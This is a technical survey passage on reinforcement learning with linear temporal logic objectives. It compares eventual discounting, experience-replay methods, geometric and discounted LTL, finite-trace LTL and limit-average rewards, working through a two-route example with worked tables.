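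1. A satisfying run contributes 1 to the scaled value, and a failing run with N visits contributes 1 − γᴺ. So (1 − γ)V = p + (1 − p) · E[1 − γᴺ | the run fails].
2. The second term is never negative, so the scaled value is at least p.
3. Since γᴺ = exp(−N log(1/γ)) and exp(−x) ≥ 1 − x, we have 1 − γᴺ ≤ N log(1/γ). The scaled value is therefore at most p + log(1/γ) · O.
4. For every policy, then, the scaled value is within log(1/γ) · O of the satisfaction probability. Choosing by value instead of by satisfaction probability can cost at most twice this error.

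The factor of 2 is in fact unnecessary. By step 2, the scaled value never underestimates a policy, so only the overestimate of the chosen policy can do harm. If p* and V* belong to the best policy and p′ and V′ to the one with the highest value, then

p* ≤ (1 − γ)V* ≤ (1 − γ)V′ ≤ p′ + log(1/γ) · O.

For γ close to 1, log(1/γ) is approximately 1 − γ, so step 3 closely resembles the earlier inequality for the target construction. But the theorem is more general because it does not require a finite number of states or policies. It also applies to neural networks in continuous environments, provided that O is finite.

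### Visits before a failure

The slow route in the original example never fails, which makes it easy to choose correctly with eventual discounting. Suppose instead that the first step onto the slow route leads to the broken state with probability 0.1. The slow route now satisfies GF goal with probability 0.9, which is the best possible. Its value at γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1. The fast route still has value 91.0, so the agent takes it and fails with certainty.

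The table shows the scaled values for several discount factors and two break probabilities:

| γ | Slow route (succeeds 90% of the time) | Fast route, b = 0.001 | Fast route, b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| 0.999999 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

For small b, the order is right only when 1 − γ is below about 9b.

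The bound also depends on the unknown b, because a run on the fast route makes 1/b visits on average before it fails, so O = 1/b. For b = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 the bound is about 20, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The published bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if γ is at least 0.99995 for b = 0.001, or at least 0.99999995 for b = 0.000001. As with the earlier constructions, a user who does not know b cannot work out which γ is high enough.

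With a finite number of states and actions, O is finite if we consider only deterministic memoryless policies, one of which is always optimal. With randomised policies, O can be infinite even in a small environment. For example, an agent at the goal might be able to stay or leave for good at each step. If it leaves with probability β, it visits the goal 1/β times on average before it fails, and this number has no upper bound because β can be as small as we like. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing such policies as "indistinguishable from actual probability-optimal policies until the heat death of the universe".

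They also point out that computers have finite precision, so a program can represent only finitely many policies, and O is therefore finite. This helps little in practice, because an ordinary 32-bit number can represent a leaving probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the agent would then make 10³⁰ visits on average before failing. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, giving guarantees for LTL objectives in continuous state and action spaces is still an open problem.

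### What indifference to delay costs

Under eventual discounting, a loop that returns to the goal every five steps has the same value as one that returns every five million. Both loops also satisfy the formula GF goal, but users usually care how long each return takes.

The indifference also makes learning harder. Suppose an agent on a grid can always reach the goal. Under the best policy, every cell has the value 1/(1 − γ), whether the goal is one step away or a thousand. With ordinary discounting, cells closer to the goal have higher values, so the agent can find the goal by moving towards higher values. With eventual discounting, a detour has the same value as a direct step, and an agent that chooses badly among equal values may never arrive.

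The rewards are also sparse. If the task is to alternate between a yellow and a red region while avoiding a blue one, the agent receives no reward until it has visited yellow and then red without touching blue. At the start of training it has to do this by chance.

Practical algorithms often still somewhat favour faster routes, because they train on runs of limited length. In Voloshin and colleagues' version for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, the return includes only rewards before the end of the run. Their longest runs with this version have 500 steps. In the original two-route example with γ = 0.99, the slow route earns about 63 in 500 steps and the fast route about 91. The slow route earns more only in runs longer than about 1,200 steps. So even where eventual discounting gives the right objective, an algorithm that adds up rewards over short runs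 may optimise a different one.

### Replaying a run with other automaton states

To deal with sparse rewards, Voloshin and colleagues use the learner's complete knowledge of the automaton. The automaton's state does not affect what happens in the environment, so a step the agent took before visiting yellow would have had the same effect if the agent had already visited yellow. The learner can therefore reuse each step as if the automaton had been in a different state, a method they call LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay.

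For Q-learning, the method takes each observed step from s to s′ and, for every automaton state q, computes the next automaton state q′ from the label of s′. It then stores the step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the reward the agent would have received. It also stores every jump that a limit-deterministic automaton allows at that point, since a jump changes only the automaton's state.

In the task with the yellow and red regions, a run that reaches only red earns nothing. The method also stores a second copy of the run, as if the agent had already visited yellow, and this copy earns a reward. The agent can therefore learn to get from yellow to red before it has completed the whole task.

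Policy-gradient methods need whole runs because they add up the later rewards. The learner can choose only the first automaton state, and the labels then determine the later states. The method creates one run for each possible first state, and more runs with jumps inserted wherever the automaton permits them.

Replay creates more rewards from the same data but adds no information about the environment. If the agent has never seen the fast route break, the relabelled runs contain no break either. When the objective is only GF goal, the method helps very little, because the next label already determines the next automaton state.

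Voloshin and colleagues ran seven experiments in four environments. Three of them used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

| Environment | Task | Learner | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, a 10 × 10 grid | alternate between yellow and blue forever, avoid red | Q-learning | 100 |
| Pacman, a 5 × 8 grid | reach the food, avoid a ghost | Q-learning | 100 |
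| Flatworld, a continuous plane | settle in yellow | Q-learning and PPO | 20 |
| Flatworld | alternate between yellow and red forever, avoid blue | Q-learning and PPO | 50 |
| Carlo, a driving simulator | pass two zones of a circular track in turn forever, never crash | PPO | 500 |

The discount factors for Q-learning ranged from 0.95 to 0.999. The baseline in each experiment was the same algorithm without counterfactual replay. The learning curves, averaged over ten random seeds, show that replay clearly helped in every environment except Carlo. The paper shows sample runs in which the agents appear to carry out their tasks, but it gives no table of final scores. It notes that nobody yet knows how to determine the satisfaction probability of a learned policy in a continuous environment.

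These experiments are good evidence for replay but hardly test eventual discounting, since no baseline used ordinary discounting. They also provide little evidence about rare failures, because only Pacman has random transitions (the ghost chases the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random), and its task is not recurring.

### Rewarding part of a cycle

Replay still gives a reward only at accepting states. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) keeps eventual discounting but also rewards progress between these states. Before training, the method lists every path in the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting state to the next. Each transition on a path with k transitions earns 1/k, so completing the path earns 1 in total. The agent is rewarded for each transition only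 once between accepting visits, so it can't earn more by repeating the same partial progress.

Some paths are impossible in the environment, such as one that requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at once when the two do not overlap. The method therefore waits until the agent reaches an accepting state or the run ends, and then uses the path that gives the highest total reward for that stretch. If the task is to visit red, green and yellow, an agent that has reached red and then green receives 1/3 for each. For the formula GF goal, the path has only one transition, so there is no partial progress to reward.

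The accompanying guarantee assumes a limit M on how late a failing run can visit an accepting state. The two-route example has no such limit, because the fast route can break after any number of visits.

Shah and colleagues apply the method to agents that have a second, ordinary reward to collect while they satisfy the formula. The agent maximises the sum of this reward and λ times the value for the formula. They prove that the formula takes priority if

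λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and ε is the gap in value between the best policies and all others. Consider the original two-route example with ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 for both parts, and only the two deterministic policies. The gap is 9.0 for b = 0.001, so λ has to exceed about 11. For b = 0.000001 the gap is only 0.0099 and λ has to exceed about 10,000. The weight thus depends on the same unknown probability as the discount factor. In practice, Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial.

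They tested the method on three recurring tasks in continuous environments. In FlatWorld the agent cycles through three regions while avoiding a fourth, in ZonesEnv a robot cycles through four regions, and in ButtonsEnv it keeps pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run:

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
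| Cycle experience replay | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual replay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual replay, trained without the ordinary reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With counterfactual replay, the agent ignored the formula and collected the ordinary reward. In FlatWorld it earned 103 on average, compared with 45 for cycle experience replay. The comparison is less direct in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, where cycle experience replay also used numerical measures of how close the agent was to each subgoal. On an easier FlatWorld task with two regions and no ordinary reward, counterfactual replay succeeded consistently, but cycle experience replay learned faster and scored higher.

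An average of about two visits per run is weak evidence for Shah and colleagues' conclusion that their policies can go through accepting cycles indefinitely. In one of their examples, an agent trained with counterfactual replay completed the task once and then made no obvious progress towards completing it again.

### Putting a price on delay again

Several later projects return to discounting time. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train one neural network to carry out many LTL tasks, including tasks it has not seen in training. They first extend the bound for eventual discounting to randomly chosen tasks, where O becomes an average over the tasks as well. They then switch to discounting every step, because eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches a goal. They accept that the resulting policy may be somewhat less likely to satisfy the task.

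DeepLTL converts each path through the automaton into a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. The network trains on random finite sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for a violation. Given a new formula, the system lists the sequences that would satisfy it, follows the one with the highest estimated value, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state, so it handles a recurring task as a series of finite ones.

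Jackermeier and Abate compare this with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Wenjie Qiu and co-authors that learns a separate skill for each proposition and combines the skills by planning. The measure is the number of completed cycles per run, averaged over 500 runs for each of five seeds:

| Recurring task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: reach e, then f without touching a | 6.7 | 17.8 |
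| LetterWorld: visit a, b, c and d, avoid e and f | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| ZoneEnv: visit blue and green | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| ZoneEnv: visit blue, green and yellow, avoid magenta | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| FlatWorld: visit two places where regions overlap | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| FlatWorld: visit one overlap, red and yellow, avoid green | 4.6 | 7.0 |

DeepLTL completes more cycles on every task, but this measure favors speed, and satisfying a GF formula doesn't depend on speed. Over 1,000 steps of the original two-route example, the fast route makes 632 visits on average and the slow route makes 200, so the fast route would score three times as high even though it is certain to fail eventually. These experiments used discount factors from 0.94 to 0.998. With ordinary discounting at 0.94, an agent prefers the fast route whenever b is below about 0.22, and at 0.998 it does so whenever b is below about 0.008. Jackermeier and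 Abate describe how to add eventual discounting to their system, but leave testing it to future work.

In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) state their objective in the same way, with a fixed discount on every step. They note that this discount introduces a bias, and that removing it takes a more elaborate objective, such as eventual discounting. They mainly contribute a different way to describe the task to the network. Each automaton state is labelled with formulas for what the agent still has to do. For a recurring goal, the remaining task GF goal never changes, so a second formula, which starts as F goal, tracks the current round. Reaching the goal produces an accepting signal and resets this formula. The program can compute these labels as the agent acts, whereas DeepLTL has to build the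 whole automaton first.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) keeps two discount factors, including one slightly below 1 that applies between visits, and makes the rewards less sparse by replacing true-or-false labels with probabilities. A state just outside the goal region might count as being at the goal with probability 0.4, and the automaton's state then becomes a probability distribution over several states. A small change in an action now slightly changes the reward, so in a simulator that can compute derivatives, the learner can work out which change would increase it.

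They tested this on a cart with a pole and on three simulated legged robots. The formula for the cart requires it to keep its speed within a limit, return repeatedly to a central region, and move the tip of the pole to two heights in turn. Two algorithms that use the derivatives achieved returns above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic learned nothing useful in 100 million steps with any of the five seeds, and PPO failed with one. When the derivative-based algorithms received ordinary true-or-false rewards, their performance fell sharply in all four environments.

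These returns only approximate the satisfaction probability. With two discount factors, for example, 1,000 quick visits followed by none can have a higher return than rare visits that continue forever. If the factors are 0.99 at the goal and 0.9999 elsewhere, the 1,000 visits have a return of 0.99996, while an endless series with 100 ordinary steps between visits has a return of only 0.50. Eventual discounting ranks the two correctly, with scaled values of 0.99996 and 1, but the difference is so small that a 0.01% chance of failure at the start of the endless series would reverse the order.

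## Discounted temporal logic and what it gives up

The methods so far keep the LTL formula as the objective and approximate it with a reward. Another approach, which Yang and colleagues list among the ways around their theorem, is to keep operators like those of LTL but give them a less demanding meaning. Learning guarantees then become possible, and one such logic translates exactly into discounted reward. However, the formula GF goal no longer requires the agent to keep visiting the goal forever.

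### Operators that expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, proposed geometric LTL (GLTL), a way to describe a task once and use the description in every environment. They begin with a task for which ordinary rewards fail, in which an agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads to the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. Only a₂ can succeed, so it is the right choice for every p below 1.

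Suppose the goal earns a reward of 1, each step in a bad state incurs a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. When p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes a₂ the better action. When p = 0.3, no value of r does, because a slip incurs the penalty at every later step, for a discounted total of 5r. The expected penalty is then 1.5r for a₂ and only r for a₁, so raising r increases a₂'s disadvantage. This happens because the total penalty depends on how many steps are spent in bad states, while the task depends only on whether there are any.

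In GLTL, each F, G or U operator has a probability θ of expiring at each step. (Littman and colleagues write μ, sometimes for the probability of expiring and sometimes for the probability of continuing.) The formula F_θ goal holds if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, which has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ if the agent first reaches the goal at step n. The formula G_θ up holds if "up" has not failed by the time the operator expires, which has probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ if the first failure comes at step n. Expiry therefore acts like a discount factor of 1 − θ.

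The task above becomes ¬bad U_θ goal. Its probability is 0 under a₁ and (1 − p)(1 − θ)² under a₂, so a₂ is better for every p below 1. (The paper names a₁ at this point, which must be a slip, since a₁ always touches a bad state.)

To find a policy, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a specification MDP, which tracks progress through the formula, moves at random when an operator expires, and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. They run it alongside the environment and give a reward of 1 for acceptance. In one example, an agent on a 25-cell grid has to reach a red cell without touching blue and then go on to green, and the combined MDP has 98 states.

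Expiry also removes the extreme sensitivity of LTL to small probabilities. If an agent leaves a safe region with probability η at each step, it satisfies G_θ safe with probability

θ / (θ + η − θη),

which is 1 for η = 0 and 0.991 for η = 0.001 when θ = 0.1.

### The trouble with nesting

Expressing a recurring goal requires nesting F inside G. Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani and four co-authors argue in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that GLTL has no clear meaning for nested operators. Littman and colleagues do give rules for building a nested formula's machine from the machines of its parts, but the results can be surprising.

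An agent that never visits the goal violates GF goal in LTL, but the machine for G_θ F_θ goal can still accept its run. Suppose θ = 0.1 for both operators. At each step, the inner operator expires with probability 0.1, and the machine rejects. If the inner operator doesn't expire, the outer one expires with probability 0.1, and the machine accepts. Each step therefore leads to rejection with probability 0.1 and acceptance with probability 0.09, so the machine eventually accepts with probability 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.474.

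Yang and colleagues gave GLTL a precise meaning in 2023. They rewrite each formula in ordinary LTL by adding, for each expiring operator, a proposition that becomes true at random steps. F_θ goal, for example, becomes ¬e U goal, where e marks the expiry of F. A formula's score on a run is the probability that the rewritten formula holds. Under this definition, the agent must still end a wait if an outer G expires during it, and a run that never visits the goal scores 0.

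The two readings also differ on the two-route example:

| Policy, with θ = 0.1 | Littman and colleagues' construction | Yang and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Never visit the goal | 0.474 | 0 |
| Slow route | 0.560 | 0.495 |
| Fast route | 0.995 | 0.991 |

Both prefer the fast route, which eventually breaks. As θ shrinks, the slow route's score approaches 5/9 under either reading, because on every lap the inner operator has four chances to expire and the outer one has five. The score approaches 1 only if the inner operator expires much less often than the outer one, just as the construction with two discount factors needs a weaker discount between visits.

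Yang and colleagues also prove that GLTL is PAC-learnable. At each step, all the operators in the formula may expire together, after which the rest of the run cannot affect the result. The probability that they have not expired together within H steps is (1 − Π)ᴴ, where Π is the product of their expiry probabilities. For an accuracy of 0.01 and an expiry probability of θ = 0.01 per operator, a formula with one operator requires a horizon of about 460 steps, and one with two operators about 46,000.

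### Values instead of verdicts

Discounted LTL handles nesting differently, and its operators involve no chance. Each formula gives a run a value between 0 and 1, and an outer operator computes its value from those of the inner formula. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced the logic to measure the quality of hardware and software. The paper's first example is the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. LTL does not distinguish a response after one step from a response after a million steps, although the difference matters to users.

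They keep the usual operators and add a discounted version of "until". The discount can be any strictly decreasing function that tends to 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1). Alur, Bastani and colleagues use a stricter version for reinforcement learning, in which every temporal operator, including X, has an exponential discount factor λ below 1. The rules are as follows:

| Formula | Value of the run |
|---|---|
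| goal | 1 if the run starts at the goal, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| X_λ φ | λ times the value of φ from the next step |
| F_λ φ | the largest value of λⁱ · (value of φ from step i), over all i |
| G_λ φ | 1 minus the largest value of λⁱ · (1 − value of φ from step i) |

To define the value of φ U_λ ψ on a run, we give each step i at which ψ might come true a score, which is the smallest of λⁱ · (value of ψ from step i) and all the λʲ · (value of φ from step j) with j < i. The formula's value is the highest score, or the least upper bound of the scores if there is no highest. The value of a policy is the expected value of its runs.

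The formula F_λ goal has value λⁿ if the first visit comes at step n, and G_λ up has value 1 − λⁿ if the first failure comes at step n. Discounted LTL agrees with GLTL on these formulas when λ = 1 − θ. The two logics differ once a formula combines operators. If an agent reaches a at step 5 and b at step 10, then F_λ a ∧ F_λ b has value λ¹⁰, or 0.349 for λ = 0.9. In GLTL the two operators expire independently, so the value is λ¹⁵, or 0.206.

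Some laws of LTL no longer hold with discounting. In LTL, ¬X goal and X ¬goal are equivalent. In the strict version, if the agent is away from the goal at the next step, the first has value 1 and the second has value λ. The formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p is a contradiction in LTL, since it requires p to always hold and eventually fail. With discounting, if p first fails at step k, the formula's value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, so an agent can score almost 0.5 by making p fail at the right step.

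For a recurring goal, let d(i) be the number of steps from step i to the next visit, with d(i) infinite if there is none. The value of F_λ goal from step i is λ^d(i), and the rule for G gives

value of G_λ F_λ goal = 1 − max over i of λⁱ(1 − λ^d(i)).

The maximum always falls at the start of a gap between visits. A gap that starts at step n and lasts m steps has a penalty of λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and only the largest penalty counts.

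### A PAC learner and an exact translation

Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC learner. If two runs carry the same labels for the first T steps, their values differ by at most about λᵀ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For an accuracy of 0.01, a horizon of 44 steps is enough when λ = 0.9, and 459 when λ = 0.99.

The learner then works on an unrolled copy of the environment that ends after T steps, in which each state records all the labels so far. At the end, the learner receives the formula's value on that sequence of labels as a reward. As with finitary formulas, known PAC algorithms can solve this task. But the construction is enormous, since even a single proposition gives about 18 trillion possible label sequences of length 44.

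As with discounted reward, very rare failures hardly affect the score. At λ = 0.99, an action that fails with probability 0.00001 per step still scores 0.999 on G_λ safe.

If all the discount factors in a formula are equal, which Alur, Bastani and colleagues call uniform discounting, a much more practical method exists. They build a reward machine with discount factor λ whose discounted sum equals the value of the formula on every run. The construction starts from the identity

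(1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1.

A proposition that is true at the first step pays 1 − λ at every step, for a total of 1, and a false one pays nothing. The other operators modify or combine the machines of simpler formulas:

1. For ¬φ, the new machine replaces each reward c by (1 − λ) − c.
2. For X_λ φ, it waits one step without paying and then starts the machine for φ. The delay multiplies the total by λ.
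3. For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and pays out whatever raises the larger of the two totals. It also stores the difference between the totals, divided by λⁿ after n steps. All later rewards together are worth at most λⁿ, so when the stored difference reaches 1 the machine that is behind can never catch up, and the new machine drops it.
4. For F_λ φ, it starts another copy of the machine for φ at each step and drops the copies that can no longer have the highest total. The construction for U_λ also has to track minimums.

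The stored differences could in principle take infinitely many values. Alur, Bastani and colleagues rule this out by showing that whenever a machine can return to an earlier state, it gives the same reward, either 0 or 1 − λ, at every step of the cycle. If two machines give equal rewards, dividing by λ at each step makes any nonzero difference grow until it reaches 1. If one gives a larger reward, the comparison also ends after finitely many steps. The reward machine is therefore finite.

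On the slow route with λ = 0.9, the machine for G_λ F_λ goal gives a reward of 0.1 at step 0, nothing during the first gap (steps 1 to 4), and 0.1 at every step from step 5 on. The discounted total is 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.690, which matches the formula for gaps.

With such a machine, any standard algorithm for discounted reward can learn a policy for the formula. This does not contradict the theorem that no discounted reward can replace LTL in an unknown environment, because the reward represents the discounted formula, not the LTL formula with the same operators. The two objectives still conflict for F goal. Jackermeier and Abate observe that maximising the value of F_λ goal is the same as maximising a discounted reward for reaching the goal, and they leave the relationship for more complex formulas to future work.

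### How much an agent has to remember

For every LTL formula and finite MDP, some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The reward machine shows that the same is true of uniformly discounted LTL, but the amount of memory can depend on λ. Consider an agent that can remain in a state where p holds or leave it for good, with the contradictory formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p as its objective. The best policy leaves after k steps, where λᵏ is close to one half, so the agent has to count to 69 for λ = 0.99 and to 693 for λ = 0.999.

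With two different discount factors, even finite memory may not be enough. Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove this with an environment of three states. The agent first waits in s₀ for a random number of steps k₀. It then moves to s₁, where p₁ holds, and can stay there for any number of steps k₁ before it moves to s₂, where p₂ holds forever. The objective is

F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ < λ₂.

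The first part rewards a long stay in s₁, and the second rewards reaching s₂ soon. A run has the value

min( λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) ).

The first term grows with k₁ and the second shrinks, so the best k₁ is where they are roughly equal. A longer initial wait reduces the first term faster than the second, because λ₁ is smaller, so the agent should then stay longer in s₁. For λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the best stay is 7 steps after a wait of 1 step, 13 after a wait of 10, and 55 after a wait of 50. The wait can be any length, so an optimal agent needs an unbounded counter.

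However, the choice an agent makes after a long wait has little effect on its score. After a wait of 50 steps, even the best choice scores only 0.000014. An agent that stops counting at some point therefore loses almost no value, which is why the PAC learner can still get within any ε of the best value with a finite memory.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can always find an optimal policy when the transition probabilities are known and there are several different discount factors. Unrolling the environment gives a policy within any chosen ε of the best value, so the difficulty is only in finding an exactly optimal one.

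Almagor and colleagues solve a related problem for systems without probabilities, which is to decide whether a system's worst run has at least a given value. With a fixed threshold, only finitely many differences in value matter, so they can translate the question into an ordinary Büchi automaton. For exponential discounting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL. They also show that some of these questions, such as whether a formula holds on every run, become undecidable if formulas may take the average of two values.

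*Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) constructs, for any ε, an automaton whose value for each run is at most ε below that of the discounted formula. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016) maximises an expected value in a probabilistic environment, but for a logic that grades runs by weights on parts of the formula. Neither paper solves the exact problem for discounted LTL in an MDP.

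### What happens to a recurring goal

LTL gives G F goal the value 1 on a run that visits the goal every fifth step forever, and 0 on a run that visits it at each of the first 50 steps and then never again. At λ = 0.9, the discounted formula G_λ F_λ goal ranks them the other way, with 0.690 for the first run and 0.995 for the second. The second run scores so high because its endless gap starts late enough to lower the score by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

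In the two-route example, the fast route's endless gap starts at a random step. Averaging over that step gives a score of

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − b)),

the same formula as for the fast route in the target construction, with λ in place of ζ. The slow route scores 1 − λ(1 − λ⁴), since its first gap is the most costly.

| λ | Slow route | Fast route, b = 0.001 | Fast route, b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
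| 0.9 | 0.690 | 0.991 | 0.99999 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.9990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.091 | 0.990 |

For b = 0.001, the slow route has the higher score once λ exceeds about 0.9845. Ordinary discounting with a reward per visit needs a discount factor above 0.99975 for the same ranking. For b = 0.000001, the thresholds are about 0.9995 and 0.99999975. The logic's thresholds are lower because only one gap counts against the slow route, reducing its score by about 4(1 − λ). When b is small, 1 − λ has to be below roughly half the square root of b, whereas with a reward per visit, one minus the discount factor has to be below b/4. The logic's requirement is considerably weaker, but it still depends on b, which the learner does not know.

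A PAC learner may also return the wrong route when λ is high enough. At λ = 0.99 and b = 0.001, the scores differ by only 0.051, so for ε = 0.1 both routes count as near-optimal.

Penalising only one gap also has a drawback. On the slow route at λ = 0.9, the first gap lowers the score by 0.310. A gap that starts at step 12 or later lowers it by at most 0.9¹², or 0.282, however long it lasts. So a run that visits the goal at steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 and then never again has the same score as the slow route, and an agent that maximises this score gains nothing by continuing after the fourth visit. At λ = 0.99, the same is true of gaps that start at step 323 or later. With a reward per visit, every further visit raises the total, though the increase soon becomes tiny.

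As λ approaches 1, the score of any fixed memoryless policy approaches its satisfaction probability. If the visits stop at step n, the penalty for the last gap is λⁿ, which approaches 1. If they continue forever in a finite environment, long gaps are so rare that the penalty for the worst one approaches 0. But the score of an individual run need not approach 1, even if the run satisfies GF goal. If a run visits the goal at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there is always a gap that starts at about the worst time for the given λ, so the score stays between about 0.75 and 0.77 however close λ is to 1.

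Almagor and colleagues' original logic avoids some of these problems because it keeps the undiscounted operators as well. They criticise an earlier discounted logic, which Eleni Mandrali proposed in 2012, for discounting every temporal operator, since one can then no longer express an ordinary "eventually". The same criticism applies to the strict version. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0.001, the four ways to discount a recurring goal give these scores:

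| Formula | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| G F goal | 1 | 0 |
| G F_λ goal | 0.656 | 0 |
| G_λ F goal | 1 | 0.991 |
| G_λ F_λ goal | 0.690 | 0.991 |

Discounting only one of the two operators is enough to rank these routes correctly for every λ. The second formula seems especially attractive because it requires the visits to continue forever and also prefers short gaps.

Neither of the two mixed formulas is PAC-learnable. The earlier environments M₁ and M₂, in which one action eventually leads to a good region and the other to a bad one, show this for both formulas. For G F_λ goal, the goal holds in the start state and the good region but not in the bad region. For G_λ F goal, it holds only in the good region. In both cases a run scores 1 if it ends in the good region and 0 if it ends in the bad one, so the same lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples applies. For a recurring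 goal, only the last formula in the table is learnable from a fixed number of samples, and it can rank the routes incorrectly.

### When the graded score is the better objective

A user who chooses the strict version can no longer tell from the score whether a route meets the objective. A score of 0.96 could come from a route with a guaranteed visit every fifth step, or from one that is certain to fail after a few hundred steps. The score is also hard to interpret without λ, since changing λ from 0.9 to 0.99 reverses the order of the two routes.

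LTL ignores timing, though, which is a defect for many tasks. At λ = 0.99, discounted LTL gives a loop that returns to the goal every five steps a score of 0.961, and one that returns every five million steps only 0.010. The designer can also choose separate discount factors for F and G. The factor for F sets how much a long gap lowers the score, and the factor for G sets how quickly later gaps stop mattering.

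Graded values also help when complete success is impossible. If a pole is certain to fall eventually, every policy satisfies G up with probability 0, so under LTL a policy that balances it for an hour is no better than one that drops it at once. The discounted value, 1 − λⁿ, increases with each additional step the pole stays up.

The score also changes little when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. If the last transition of each lap on the slow route leads to the broken state with probability 0.0001, the score at λ = 0.99 falls only from 0.961 to 0.959. With uniform discounting, this robustness follows directly from the translation into discounted reward.

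### Runs that end

One can also avoid the infinite future by ending every run. LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013, has the same syntax as LTL but evaluates formulas on finite sequences, so some operators need new rules for the end of a sequence. In *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025), a "next" formula is false at the last step because no next step exists, and φ U ψ holds only if ψ comes true by the last step.

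If all runs have a fixed length, every LTLf formula is finitary, so a PAC learner exists. Finite automata without a condition on infinite repetition are enough to check the formulas, and planning becomes simpler. But recurring goals lose their meaning. GF goal requires that, at every step, the agent is at the goal then or at some later step. No step follows the last one, so the agent must be at the goal at the last step, and this also satisfies the requirement at all earlier steps. The formula therefore means only that the run ends at the goal, as *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) points out.

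FG goal means the same, because it requires the agent to stay at the goal from some step until the end, and that step can be the last one.

In the two-route example, the result depends on when the run happens to stop:

| Last step | Slow route | Fast route, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.905 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.007 |

The slow route is at the goal only at steps that are multiples of five. One more step reverses the ranking, and a longer run does not help. A designer can instead limit the length of each gap, as in the earlier finitary formula with a total horizon T.

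LTLf objectives are also not guaranteed to be learnable if the length of the run has no bound. Suppose an agent may act for any number of steps and succeeds if its history satisfies the formula at some point. The objective is then a guarantee formula such as F goal, which no algorithm can PAC-learn.

A recent extension called LTLf+ applies finite-trace formulas to the prefixes of an infinite run. According to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), it is as expressive as LTL on infinite runs but can still use the efficient automata techniques developed for finite traces. LTLf+ can again express a true recurring goal, and the theorem on infinite-horizon formulas still applies to that goal.

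## Average rewards with memory and learning in the limit

Limit-average reward and the recurring objective GF goal both depend only on the long run, but the average measures how often the agent visits the goal, while GF goal requires only that the visits never stop.

### What an average can express

Alur and colleagues show that limit-average reward can replace both reachability and safety formulas. For F goal, the agent receives 0 at each step until it reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. Every policy's expected average therefore equals its probability of satisfying the formula. For G ¬trap, the agent receives 1 at each step until it enters the trap and 0 afterwards.

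In the earlier example, the gamble reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and the patient action reaches it with probability q per step. The patient action now earns 1 and the gamble 0.9 for every q above 0, so there is no threshold to guess.

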